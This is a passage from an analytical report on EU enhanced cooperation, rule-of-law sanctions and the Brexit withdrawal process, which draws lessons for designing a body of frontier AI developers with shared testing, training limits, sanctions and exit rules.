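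6. Any other state may join later if it meets the conditions and accepts the laws already in force. The Commission has four months to confirm its entry or to tell it what is missing. After a second refusal the state can appeal to the Council, where the participants decide.

The group must not distort competition or create barriers to trade between member states. It must respect the rights of the states outside it, and those states must not obstruct it. None of these articles provides for a participant that wants to leave.

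The procedure has been available since 1999, but states first used it in 2010, for divorces between people of different nationalities. In December 2025 EU leaders chose it for a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, so that Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia would not have to share the cost.

### A patent that worked and a tax that did not

For decades, companies have been able to apply once to the European Patent Office for protection in most of Europe, but once granted, the patent split into national patents with separate fees, translation rules and courts. Attempts to create a single patent for the whole EU failed repeatedly, in later years because of disputes over languages. In March 2011 the Council let 25 states go ahead without Italy and Spain, which objected to a system based on English, French and German. Both countries sued, and the Court of Justice dismissed their case in 2013. Spain then challenged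 the patent laws themselves and lost again in 2015.

The unitary patent started on 1 June 2023. According to the European Patent Office's *Operation of the Unitary Patent system* (2025), it covers 18 states with 317 million people, and owners chose it for 28% of the European patents granted in 2025, up from 17.5% in 2023. The Office had registered almost 79,000 unitary patents by the end of 2025. Each costs an estimated €7,388 over ten years, compared with €10,767 for a conventional patent maintained in four countries. The Office runs the system and wants every EU state to join, so its praise is hardly neutral. The take-up is more convincing evidence, since companies are free to choose the old system.

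Seven of the 25 participating states are still outside the working system because they have not ratified the separate treaty that created the new patent court it depends on. Ireland, for example, needs a referendum because the treaty transfers judicial power from Irish courts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government postponed the vote to allow more public debate, the patent attorneys D Young & Co report.

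The financial transaction tax began in a similar way. In 2011 the Commission proposed a small EU-wide tax on trades in shares, bonds and derivatives, but in June 2012 ministers found that it did not have enough support. The European Parliament's *Common system of financial transaction tax* records that seven states then asked to go ahead as a group and four more announced that they would follow. The European Commission drafted a law for the group, the *Proposal for a Council Directive implementing enhanced cooperation* (2013), and justified it partly by the costs that the financial crisis had left to governments and citizens. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* gives the minimum rates as 0.1% for most trades and 0.01% for derivatives.

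Governments feared that trading would move to places without the tax. Sweden had taxed share trades from 1984 to 1991, and much of the trading in large Swedish companies had moved to London. The Commission tried to prevent a repeat by proposing to tax a trade anywhere in the world if either party was based in a participating state, or if the security came from one. This worried the British government, because London's banks would have to pay even though Britain had stayed out. Britain sued in 2013, and the Court dismissed the case as premature because the participating states had not yet adopted a tax.

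The group never adopted the tax. Estonia left in March 2016, and the remaining ten members had to agree on the law unanimously. They could have switched to majority voting among themselves, but only by another unanimous decision. The Commission announced in its 2026 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. The tax now has no political prospects, but the withdrawal becomes formal only when the EU's Official Journal publishes it, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The European Parliament's *A coherent tax framework for the EU's financial sector* (2026), a resolution of 7 July, still referred to the withdrawal as an announcement.

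Fear of relocation cannot be the whole explanation, though. At least seven member states levy their own financial transaction tax, according to the European Parliament's resolution. France and Italy tax trades in the shares of large domestic companies wherever the trade happens, so an investor cannot avoid the tax by using a foreign exchange. Derivatives are much easier to move, and the participants disagreed for years about how many of them to include.

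### Kölliker's theory

Kölliker (2001) argues in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union* that whether a leading group attracts the states that first stayed out depends mainly on whether it can keep the benefits of its cooperation from outsiders. Benefits that can be withheld in this way are called excludable.

Suppose a common rule costs each member 2 and brings each member a benefit of 3. If outsiders get none of the benefit, a hesitant state gains 1 by joining and 0 by staying out, so it joins. If outsiders get the full benefit, the state gains 3 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it free-rides. If it can also attract business worth 1 from members, staying out is worth 4.

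Whether users compete for the benefit also matters, though less. A telephone network becomes more useful with each new user, whereas each new boat in a fishing ground leaves fewer fish for the rest. The theory predicts the strongest pull where outsiders can be excluded from a benefit that grows with membership, and the weakest where nobody can be excluded and one party's gain is another's loss. It also predicts that willing states will be slower to form a group there, because they can see that the others will not follow.

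Kölliker's article compared four policies. Three of them, the euro, Schengen and the Dublin Convention, which settles which country handles an asylum claim, had the features of a network that can exclude outsiders, and he counted all three as successes. The fourth, tax harmonisation, proved extraordinarily difficult. Mobile capital is like the fish, because a country that keeps its taxes low draws it away from countries that have agreed to raise theirs. In a later book, he found support for the theory in 15 cases from the mid-1980s to the end of the 1990s. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig describe that study as the most comprehensive at the time of their review.

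The patent and the tax are a fair test of Kölliker's theory, because he developed it before either group existed. A state outside the patent system cannot offer companies the single patent on its territory, and the patent is worth more with each country it covers. Italy joined the patent group in 2015, two years after losing its court case against it, and Romania became the 18th state in the working system in 2024. Spain is still outside, but this costs it less because Spanish companies, like American and Chinese ones, can obtain unitary patents for the 18 states. The tax turned out as the theory predicts for a good that outsiders can draw away. Voting rules may also have contributed to the different outcomes, since most of the patent law needed only a majority of the participants, although its translation rules needed unanimity.

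The euro fits the theory less well than its growth from 11 members to 21 suggests. The states that joined after 1999 had either wanted the euro from the start or promised, on entering the EU, to adopt it. The three that were unwilling at the beginning, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom, never joined. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig argue that the countries with opt-outs stayed out because their governments feared losing referendums. They also mention that the United Kingdom accepted the EU's rules on workers' rights after a change of government in 1997. It did so because of the new government's ideology, which the theory leaves out, and not because of any disadvantage of staying out.

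In 2014 Frank Schimmelfennig and Thomas Winzen analysed a new dataset of exemptions in the EU's treaties and found two kinds. Some come from enlargement, when old members fear competition from a poorer newcomer or the newcomer needs time to adapt, and these usually expire. Others come from treaty reforms that touch on national sovereignty and identity, and these tend to last. Material benefits can therefore persuade a member to accept a rule it finds expensive, but they have much less effect on a member that objects to the rule in principle.

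A leading group can also push outsiders further away. In a model by Christian Jensen and Jonathan Slapin, summarised by Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, when reluctant states leave, the keener ones set the rules. They choose closer integration than the whole membership would have accepted, so latecomers have more to catch up on. The EU makes catching up harder by requiring late entrants to accept all existing laws, but without that requirement states could wait outside while others did the work and then renegotiate.

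### Which AI duties would attract outsiders

Kölliker wrote about European states, so applying his theory to AI is an extrapolation. But the theory does separate duties that a developers' body could leave optional from those it would have to require of every member.

| Duty | Can members keep the benefit to themselves? | Likely effect on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | Yes, while the results are confidential | Joins |
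| Meeting the conditions for market access | Yes, if governments enforce them | Joins if the market is large |
| Reporting incidents | Only in part | Weak reason to join |
| Protecting models from theft | Hardly | Weak reason to join |
| Limiting training | No | Stays out and gains a lead |

Shared test results are the closest match to the patent. A developer that contributes its results gets those of its rivals, and the comparison improves with each contributor. The body could therefore start with two or three members, and others might join once they saw the benefit. But this incentive depends on keeping the results from non-members. If the body published every result, as many people outside the industry would want, a developer could read them all without contributing any. A reasonable compromise would be to publish whether each model passed but share the methods and detailed data only among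 members.

Market access is the strongest incentive to accept the body's rules, provided that governments refuse to let a company sell a frontier model without the body's approval. Through the EEA, Norway accepts rules on which it has no vote in order to sell freely in the EU. This also suggests applying the body's rules where a model is sold, because a company cannot move its customers. If the rules applied only where models are trained, a company could avoid them by moving its data centre, much as traders avoided Sweden's tax by trading abroad.

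After an incident, the body could give only its members the full technical account of what went wrong. But it would be reckless to keep the warning itself from outsiders, because an accident at a developer outside the body could harm everyone. Security has a similar problem, because the developer pays for the protection while everybody benefits if a dangerous model is not stolen. The body could offer its members private warnings about attackers, but these may be worth less to a developer than the security costs.

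Training limits belong at the bottom of Kölliker's ranking. If some developers reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down, they reduce it just as much for a company that keeps racing. Because that company also profits from the others' restraint, training limits resemble tax harmonisation more than an ordinary public good such as clean air. If a leading group only limited its own training, others would probably not follow. The group can solve this by tying the limit to a benefit it can withhold, so that a developer must accept the limit to get its models approved or see other members' test data.

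### A narrow binding core

A proposal from July 2026 divides duties along similar lines. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, recommends three layers of rules for states:

- A binding core would cover loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm.
- Voluntary technical cooperation would cover shared testing methods, common formats for incident reports and standards for documenting models.
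- Each state would keep full discretion over everything else, such as content rules, data policy and industrial strategy.

The core would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations and show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on stricter common standards only for the banks whose collapse could spread worldwide, and each country kept control of its other banking rules.

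The division mostly fits Kölliker's theory, since common testing methods and reporting formats spread on their own once enough others use them. Stauffacher makes the same point in observing that divergence is expensive. He is less convincing on why states would accept the core. He argues that avoiding outcomes that endanger everyone does not seriously constrain anyone's development, but a state can want catastrophe avoided and still prefer that other states do what is needed to avoid it.

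His main inducement is access to the technology. States that accept the duties would get help with adapting open models and building shared computing centres, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Stauffacher warns that many poorer countries think that promise was poorly kept. Even a generous offer would mainly attract countries without a frontier developer. The core needs restraint from the leading companies and their home states, which already have the models and the computing power.

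The boundary between the layers also depends on testing, because a system enters the core partly on the basis of its demonstrated capabilities. If testing is voluntary, a developer can keep a model out of the core by not testing it thoroughly. The core would therefore have to include a common minimum of testing.

### When exemptions hollow out the core

Critics of partial membership fear that exemptions will spread until little of the common rule remains. *Governing Diversity*, a comparison of the EU with federal states, links this fear to beliefs about what holds a union together. It expects people who favour common rules to see different rules for different members as a threat to the whole system, and to resist them most where members have to share burdens. A limit on training is one such burden.

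Whether one exemption leads other members to break a limit depends on how many rivals each will tolerate exceeding it. Suppose a body of five developers exempts A from its training limit, and A exceeds it. B will comply only if no rival exceeds the limit, C if at most one does, D if at most two do, and E if at most three do. B stops complying because of A, and C, D and E then stop in turn. If B tolerated one rival above the limit, all four would keep complying. The limit's survival can therefore depend on the least tolerant member, and nobody knows in advance how much that member will tolerate.

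The EU has survived Denmark's opt-outs partly because they mostly disadvantage Denmark itself. Denmark lost its vote at Europol and has no say over the interest rates it follows, while the euro works no worse without it. An opt-out from a training limit would instead harm the other members. Developers could probably opt out of sharing test data, or sign only some chapters of a code (as the EU already allows), without much harm to the rest. If a developer needs more time to meet a security standard, its exemption should have an end date, as the EU's exemptions for new members usually do.

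The patent court's starting condition is the best device to copy for the training limit. Managing IP's *EU states sign patent litigation agreement* reported in 2013 that the treaty would take effect only after thirteen countries had ratified it, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, where the most European patents were in force. A training limit could similarly take effect only after the developers with the most computing power had accepted it, so that none of them would have to slow down first. But any one of them could then delay all the others. Germany delayed the patent court in this way after its Constitutional Court annulled the first ratification law in 2020, and the patent court did not open until 2023.

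## Members that stay but break the rules

Poland and Hungary disobeyed EU rules on courts and asylum for years. Neither had an opt-out from those rules, and neither government wanted to leave the EU. The EU can sue a member like this, fine it, withhold money from it and, in theory, take away its vote, but it cannot expel it.

### Infringement proceedings and fines

The ordinary remedy is an infringement action under Articles 258 to 260 of the TFEU. The Commission first writes to the government, then sends a formal opinion with a deadline, and finally sues in the Court of Justice. The first judgment normally only declares that the state has broken the law. To get a fine, the Commission has to sue again and show that the state has not complied with that judgment. According to the Court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-123/22* (2024), the Court can impose a penalty without a second action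 if a state has not reported how it has put an EU directive into national law.

One member can also sue another. Czechia sued Poland in 2021, claiming that Turów, a Polish coal mine, was draining Czech groundwater. The Court ordered Poland to stop mining there until the judgment and, when Poland carried on, fined it €500,000 a day. The two governments settled early in 2022.

Case C-123/22 shows how slow the ordinary route can be. The Commission opened proceedings over Hungary's asylum system in December 2015. Five years later the Court found that Hungary was restricting access to the asylum procedure, detaining applicants unlawfully and removing people without the required safeguards. Hungary closed the border zones where it had held applicants but changed little else. On 13 June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of delay. The lump sum was more than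 190 times what the Commission had asked for, and the daily penalty was more than 60 times. The judges considered the breach unprecedented because Hungary was deliberately evading a whole common policy and shifting its share of the work and cost onto the other states.

Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds due to it, as Telex's *European Court of Justice imposes €200 million fine on Hungary* (2024) had said it could. Hungary still did not comply. In September 2026, Sereg's *Miért fizet az állam napi egymillió eurós bírságot?* (2026) put the cost at about €1 billion, which fits 822 days at €1 million plus the €200 million lump sum. Over a year, the daily penalty comes to less than 0.2% of Hungary's economic output, and a government that expects a policy to win votes can afford that. Péter Magyar, who became prime minister in May 2026, did not end the breach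 quickly either. In December his government still hoped for a deal to lift the fine, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026).

The Court can act much faster through interim orders, which apply while a case is running. In April 2021 the Commission sued Poland over a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. In July the Court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work, and in October it fined Poland €1 million a day for not doing so. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022, and the Court halved the daily fine in April 2023 because Poland had partly complied. By the final judgment that June, the total was more than €550 million. The fine on Poland came within seven months of the lawsuit, whereas the fine on Hungary came eight and a half years after the Commission opened proceedings. A developers' body would therefore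 need interim orders as well as a fast tribunal.

Infringement actions over attacks on the rule of law have been relatively rare, according to Verfassungsblog's *Rule of Law Chickens Coming Home to Roost* (2024). Each action also concerns particular laws or practices, but a government that wants to control the courts can change many laws at once.

### Article 7 and the two vetoes

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) deals with a government whose conduct as a whole threatens the EU's founding values, including democracy and the rule of law. The Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures* describes it as a last resort. The article provides for three decisions, each with its own threshold.

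| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed in an EU of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a clear risk of a serious breach | Council | Four fifths of the other states (21 of 26) |
| Finding of a serious and persistent breach | European Council (the national leaders) | All the other states, though abstentions do not block |
| Suspension of rights, such as the right to vote | Council | 72% of the other states (19 of 26) with 65% of their population |

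The accused state has no vote at any point. The European Parliament must consent to a warning or a finding, which requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members, as the civil society organisation ECNL (2025) explains. A suspended state keeps all its duties under the treaties, so it would have to obey new laws it could not vote on.

The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, promised to veto any sanctions against Poland, and the Polish government made the same promise to Hungary. The treaties exclude only the accused state from the vote and require all 26 others to agree, so two offending states can block sanctions against each other.

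The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argued in 2016 that the EU could sanction Poland only if it acted against Hungary too. If the EU accused both together, it could try to bar each from voting on the other. But the treaty refers to "the Member State in question" in the singular, and the other governments never tested her idea.

The Council held hearings for years without putting a warning to the vote, and the two vetoes do not fully explain why. Blocking a warning takes six states, so Poland and Hungary could not have done it alone. Other governments were probably reluctant to judge a fellow member, and a warning mattered less when everyone knew that no suspension could follow.

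### Withholding money

In December 2020 the EU adopted a conditionality regulation that lets the Council suspend payments to a state by qualified majority instead of unanimity, on a proposal from the Commission. The Council can do this only if a breach of the rule of law affects the EU's budget or financial interests, or seriously risks doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. Rigged public contracts and prosecutors who ignore fraud qualify, but pressure on newspapers usually would not.

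Poland and Hungary could not veto the regulation, so they blocked the EU's long-term budget, which needed unanimity. They gave way after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court had ruled on it. The Court upheld it in February 2022. The EU has withheld more money under the conditions attached to individual funds than under the regulation.

| Money withheld | Basis | What happened |
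|---|---|---|
| Hungary: about €6.3 billion in regional funds, from December 2022 | Conditionality regulation | Council released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
| Hungary: about €10.2 billion in regional funds | Fund rules on fundamental rights | Commission released it in December 2023 after a reform of the courts |
| Hungary: about €10 billion in pandemic recovery money | Recovery fund conditions | Commission found in November 2026 that Hungary had met all but one condition |
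| Poland: up to €137 billion in regional and recovery money | Fund rules and recovery fund conditions | Commission opened access in February 2024 |

Most of the €2.1 billion missing from the first row had lapsed, because the EU cancels regional funds that a country does not use in time. So a freeze can become a permanent loss, which puts more pressure on a government than a delay does.

Hungary reduced the pressure by using its vetoes on other matters. In December 2022 it was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. It dropped both objections in a deal with the other governments that cut the proposed freeze from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion. A year later the Commission released the €10.2 billion the day before a summit at which Orbán had threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán left the room while the other leaders approved the talks. The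 Commission denied any connection, but the European Parliament sued it over the release. Majority voting on sanctions therefore offers limited protection if the offender keeps a veto over something else the others want.

### What changed with the governments

The EU gave up most of its leverage over Poland before the court reforms became law. Donald Tusk's government replaced the nationalist one in December 2023. Two months later the Commission opened access to the frozen money based on a reform plan, and in May 2024 it closed the Article 7 case. But President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, sent important laws on the courts to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing them.

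Magyar's government came to power in Hungary after an election in April 2026. It amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, gave the anti-corruption authority more power and tightened conflict-of-interest rules, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The Council ended its measures under the conditionality regulation on 13 October. Freund's *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026) reports that three members of the European Parliament visited Budapest and found that the reforms largely met the Commission's conditions, though it remained to be seen whether they would work in practice. Hungary missed one condition for the recovery money, and sources quoted in Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) said the penalty should be "minimal".

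The Article 7 case against Hungary is still open. The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament that includes Magyar's party, called for the case to end in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*. The Socialists want more reforms first, and the question has become tied to talks about how to share out the Parliament's senior posts, according to Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026).

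Financial pressure won some concessions from the old governments. Poland abolished its disciplinary chamber, and Hungary created the anti-corruption authority that Magyar later strengthened. But both countries made their largest changes only after voters replaced the government. The frozen funds may have contributed to those election results, since Magyar campaigned on getting them released, but nobody can separate their effect from that of inflation or corruption scandals.

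### Why the EU cannot expel a member

The EU treaties have no end date and no clause for expelling a member. Every member would have to agree to add such a clause, including any that feared being expelled. If a state seriously breaches a treaty, general treaty law lets the other parties end the treaty with that state by unanimous agreement. Most EU lawyers think this rule does not apply within the EU, because the EU treaties have their own procedures for dealing with breaches.

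Supporters of an expulsion clause argue that a government that no longer respects the common rules should not keep voting on laws that bind everyone else. It can also demand concessions in exchange for dropping its veto, as Hungary did in 2022. And a government that knows it cannot be expelled has less reason to take warnings seriously.

Opponents of expulsion point to the people who would lose their rights. Many Hungarian students lost access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme because of a dispute over how their universities were run, and expulsion would have taken away every Hungarian's right to live and work in the other member states. A majority might also threaten to expel a member merely because its government was unpopular. But the most important objection for a developers' body is that expulsion ends the member's duties along with its rights.

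Expelling a member can remove legal protection from the people who most need it, as happened when Russia was expelled from the Council of Europe. This human rights organisation is separate from the EU and, unlike the EU, has an expulsion clause. It expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the other members could hardly have kept it. Six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights can still judge what Russia did before that date, but victims of later Russian abuses cannot bring a case there.

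### Sanctions in a developers' body

If a developer's home state did not impose the same training limit, expulsion would free the developer from it. The threat of expulsion would then deter only a developer that could not do without the benefits of membership, such as permission to sell its models in large markets, and the body would lose this leverage once it expelled the developer. Suspension is the better sanction, because the body can take away a developer's vote and its access to other members' test results while the limit and the inspections continue. The EU can also deduct fines from money it owes a member state. The body should copy this by requiring each developer to pay a large deposit on joining, from which it could deduct fines.

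The EU's thresholds for sanctions would not suit a small body either. The table leaves out the accused member and ignores population.

| Votes required | EU of 27 | Body of five | Body of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 of 26 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Four fifths | 21 of 26 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 72% | 19 of 26 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| More than half | 14 of 26 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

In a body of four, every threshold except a simple majority lets a single ally protect the offender. Even with a simple majority, two offenders in a body of five could protect each other with the help of one more member, so neither should vote on the other's case. A member should lose that vote only after the independent tribunal has found against it. If an accusation were enough, two developers in a body of four could accuse the other two and then decide the matter between themselves.

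The safest rule is that a tribunal finding triggers the sanction automatically, unless a majority of the members with no finding against them votes to lift it. If the tribunal finds that A and B in a body of five have both broken the limit, at least two of the other three members would have to vote to lift the sanction on either of them.

The EU has used a similar rule since 2011 for euro countries that run excessive deficits. A fine the Commission proposes stands unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it. The Commission also wanted this rule in the conditionality regulation, but the governments replaced it with an ordinary vote. The rule has not made the EU strict about deficits. In 2016, the Commission proposed a fine of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had missed their targets. A developers' body should therefore fix the scale of its penalties in advance, so that nobody can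 choose zero.

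## Article 50 and the United Kingdom's departure

The EU cannot expel a member, but any member may leave under Article 50 of the TEU. Only the United Kingdom has done so. It gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after 47 years of membership. Its departure, known as Brexit, is the best available test of how an exit clause works when a large and reluctant member uses it.

### The withdrawal procedure

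Article 50 of the European Union's treaty sets out these steps:

1. The state decides to leave "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". It needs no reason and no permission, whereas most federal constitutions give their parts no such right.
2. It notifies the European Council, which starts a two-year clock.
3. The other leaders set guidelines, and the EU negotiates an agreement with the state on the terms of its departure, taking account of their future relationship.
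4. The European Parliament consents, and the Council approves the agreement with the votes of 72% of the remaining states, representing 65% of their population.
5. The treaties stop applying to the state when the agreement takes effect. If there is no agreement, they stop applying two years after the notification, unless the departing state and all the others agree on more time.
6. A former member that wants to return has to apply like any other country.

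A withdrawing state keeps its duties and most of its rights until it leaves. It cannot take part in the other members' discussions and decisions about its withdrawal, but it still votes on everything else.

The voting rules make it harder to extend the talks than to approve a withdrawal agreement, because any one government can refuse an extension but none can block the agreement alone in the Council. If the talks fail, the state still leaves, without any arrangements for trade, money or its citizens abroad.

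### Doubts about a right to leave

Before December 2009 the treaties had no exit clause, and lawyers disagreed about whether a state could leave. The treaties had no end date, and in its 1964 ruling on primacy the Court of Justice described the transfer of powers as a permanent limitation of the states' sovereign rights. Under general treaty law, a state can leave a treaty without an exit clause if all the other parties agree. Otherwise it must show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Politicians tended to assume that leaving was possible, and the United Kingdom held a referendum on its membership in 1975. Germany's Constitutional Court took the view in 1993 that Germany could ultimately leave.

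Greenland's departure did not settle whether a member state could leave, because Greenland is part of Denmark. It had joined with Denmark in 1973, although about 70% of its voters had opposed membership, largely because they wanted to control their own fishing grounds. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, and 53% voted to leave in 1982. Denmark then negotiated a treaty amendment, which every member state had to ratify, and Greenland left on 1 February 1985. The remaining members paid to keep fishing in its waters, and Greenland kept tariff-free access for its fish. Greenland had only about 50,000 people, but it got good terms because the other members wanted access to its fishing grounds.

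The exit clause came from the Convention on the Future of Europe, an assembly of national and European politicians that drafted a constitution for the EU in 2002 and 2003. Some members wanted no exit clause, and others would have limited it to states that rejected a change to the treaties. The Convention's steering group reasoned that because many lawyers believed states could leave even without a clause, the EU could not make departure conditional on an agreement. A state therefore leaves after two years even if the talks fail. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but the governments carried the clause over into the Lisbon Treaty. John Kerr, the British diplomat who drafted it, later said he had imagined a dictator using it in anger after the EU had suspended his country's rights.

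### From the referendum to departure

On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of British voters chose to leave the European Union. Prime Minister David Cameron, who had called the referendum and campaigned to stay, resigned, and Theresa May succeeded him. The other EU governments refused to negotiate until the UK gave notice that it was leaving. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of Parliament to give notice, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had created. Parliament passed the act, and May notified the European Council on 29 March 2017. Her cabinet did not agree on a detailed plan for future trade until July 2018, more than 15 months into the 24 that Article 50 allowed for negotiation, and two senior ministers resigned over the plan within days.

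The legal study *Withdrawal from the European Union* points out that the EU institutions largely negotiated as they would with an outside country. The 27 remaining governments also decided that trade would be discussed only after enough progress on citizens' rights, money and the Irish border. The British government wanted to discuss everything at the same time but gave way on the first day of talks. Citizens' rights were urgent because several million people had moved between the UK and the rest of the EU. *Article 50 TEU* (2016), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), had warned that rights based on EU citizenship would end on departure unless they were protected.

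The dispute over money arose because the EU promises funds for projects years before it pays them out. The other 27 member states wanted the UK to pay its share of everything the EU had promised while the UK was a member, plus its share of liabilities such as officials' pensions. A House of Lords committee concluded in March 2017 that the UK would have no enforceable obligation to pay if it left without an agreement. But the government wanted a trade deal, so that December it accepted most of the EU's demand. The Treasury put the cost at £35 billion to £39 billion.

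Northern Ireland was harder to settle because leaving the EU's customs union and single market would create a customs border with Ireland, and checks there might endanger the 1998 peace agreement. May's deal of November 2018 contained a "backstop", which would have kept the whole UK in a customs union with the EU until the two sides agreed on an alternative. The House of Commons rejected the deal three times in early 2019, the first time by 230 votes. One of the main objections was that the UK could not leave the backstop without the EU's consent, although it could leave the EU itself without that consent.

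With no deal approved, the UK needed more time, and every other government had to agree to it.

| Decision in 2019 | End date the UK requested | End date the other leaders set |
|---|---|---|
| March | 30 June 2019 | 22 May if the Commons approved the deal within a week, otherwise 12 April |
| April | 30 June 2019 | 31 October 2019 |
| October | 31 January 2020 | 31 January 2020 |

The extensions were awkward for the EU too. The UK had to elect members of the European Parliament in May 2019, three years after voting to leave. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a leading Conservative supporter of Brexit, suggested that if the UK was stuck in the EU, it should be as difficult as possible and veto budget increases.

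Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and replaced the backstop. Under his version, Northern Ireland alone would follow the EU's customs rules and many of its rules on goods, with checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. He won an election in December, and the UK left on 31 January 2020. Until the end of that year it followed EU rules without a vote on them, while the two sides negotiated a trade agreement, which they finished a week before the deadline. The agreement removed tariffs and quotas but left the UK outside the single market. In 2023 the UK and the EU eased the checks on goods going from Great Britain to Northern Ireland.

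### Taking back a notice

Article 50 has no provision on revoking a notification to leave. The European Commission originally called notification "a point of no return", according to the Westmeath Examiner's *European Commission's Article 50 Fact Sheet*. A group of mostly Scottish politicians, including Andy Wightman, asked a Scottish court whether that was right, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice as case C-621/18.

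The Commission and the Council now argued that a state could revoke its notice only if all the other governments agreed. Otherwise, they feared, a state could give notice to extract concessions, revoke just before the deadline, and start a new two-year period. The Court ruled on 10 December 2018 that a state can revoke on its own. Under Article 50, a state notifies an "intention" to leave, and an intention can change. If the other states could refuse a revocation, they could also force a state out against its will, which the treaties do not allow.

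A state can revoke its notice to leave until the withdrawal agreement enters into force or, if there is none, until the two-year period and any extension run out. The revocation must be unequivocal and unconditional and must follow a democratic process (Lester, *ECJ confirms that Article 50 is unilaterally revocable by the United Kingdom*, 2018). The state then remains a member on unchanged terms (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The United Kingdom is free to revoke unilaterally the notification*, 2018). The UK would therefore have kept its opt-outs and budget rebate had it revoked its notice.

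The judgment offers little protection against tactical notices. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, had proposed that a state must also act in good faith. The judges left that condition out, which gives the departing state more discretion, as a commentary by the DCU Brexit Institute notes. A revocation must be unconditional, which prevents a state from partly maintaining its threat to leave, but the state can still give notice again a year later. Martinico and Simoncini (2020), in *Wightman and the Perils of Britain’s Withdrawal*, criticise the judgment partly for its political risks. Nobody knows how serious the danger is, because no state has ever revoked a notice. The British government refused to do so in 2019, despite a petition signed by more than six million people.

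### How the clock moved bargaining power

Each side's bargaining power depends on what it would lose if the talks failed. In 2016 British exports to the other members were worth about 12% of the UK's economic output, while their exports to the UK were worth about 3% of theirs. To illustrate the effect of such a difference, suppose that without a deal the departing member would lose 6 and the remaining members 2, and that a deal avoids both losses. If the two sides split the total gain of 8 equally, each ends up 4 better off than without a deal. The departing member is then at −2 and the others at +2, so it has in effect given them 2. If each side stood to lose 4, neither would give the other anything.

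The deadline adds to this pressure. Companies that fear a sudden break start moving staff and stock before it arrives, so the departing country bears some of the economic costs while its government is still negotiating. The government can get more time only if every other member agrees, and each can ask for something in return.

A right to revoke should have the opposite effect. If the departing member in the example could cancel its departure at a loss of 1, it would reject any deal that left it worse off than −1. But the right strengthens a member's position only if the other members think it might use the right. May had promised to carry out the referendum result, so the other governments had little reason to expect her to cancel the departure.

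The British concessions on the order of the talks and on money fit this account, as do the extension dates, but the clause was not the only cause. The British government gave notice before it had a detailed plan, and it lost its majority in an early election in June 2017. The other 27 member states also stayed unusually united, supporting Ireland on the border even though most of them had little at stake there.

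The clause also puts much less pressure on a member that wants no relationship with the others after it leaves. The law firm CMS's *Brexit (4): the Article 50 process* observes that the procedure would work well for a state that did not want to replace its membership with a new relationship. If, in the example, the departing member loses nothing from failure and the others still lose 2, the payment goes the other way and the others have to give it 1. A developer that left a common body to train without limits might be in that position.

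### What leaving cost

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, assumes that the post-Brexit trade agreement will make the country 4% less productive in the long run than it would have been inside the EU. This figure is a forecast based on outside studies of what would happen if the UK left with a typical free trade agreement. Productivity would be lower mainly because paperwork and separate product rules reduce trade, so the UK specialises less in what it does best. The OBR's *Brexit analysis* estimates that two-fifths of the loss, or 1.6 percentage points, had occurred before the agreement took effect, because uncertainty had discouraged investment. It also assumes that exports and imports will both be about 15% lower than if the UK had stayed. The OBR acknowledges that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine make the effect of Brexit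 very difficult to isolate.

*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to estimate that Brexit had reduced the UK's economic output by 6% to 8% by 2025.

In one, they compared the growth of output per person in the UK with that of 33 other countries, which had grown at a similar rate before the referendum. No single average of those countries is obviously right, so they tried five. These put the British shortfall at between 6% and 10%, with a mean of 8%. The smallest figure came from an average that gives most weight to large economies close to the UK. One of the largest came from a synthetic control, a blend of countries that a program chooses to match the UK before 2016 as closely as possible. The United States made up 61% of this blend, followed by Estonia and Greece.

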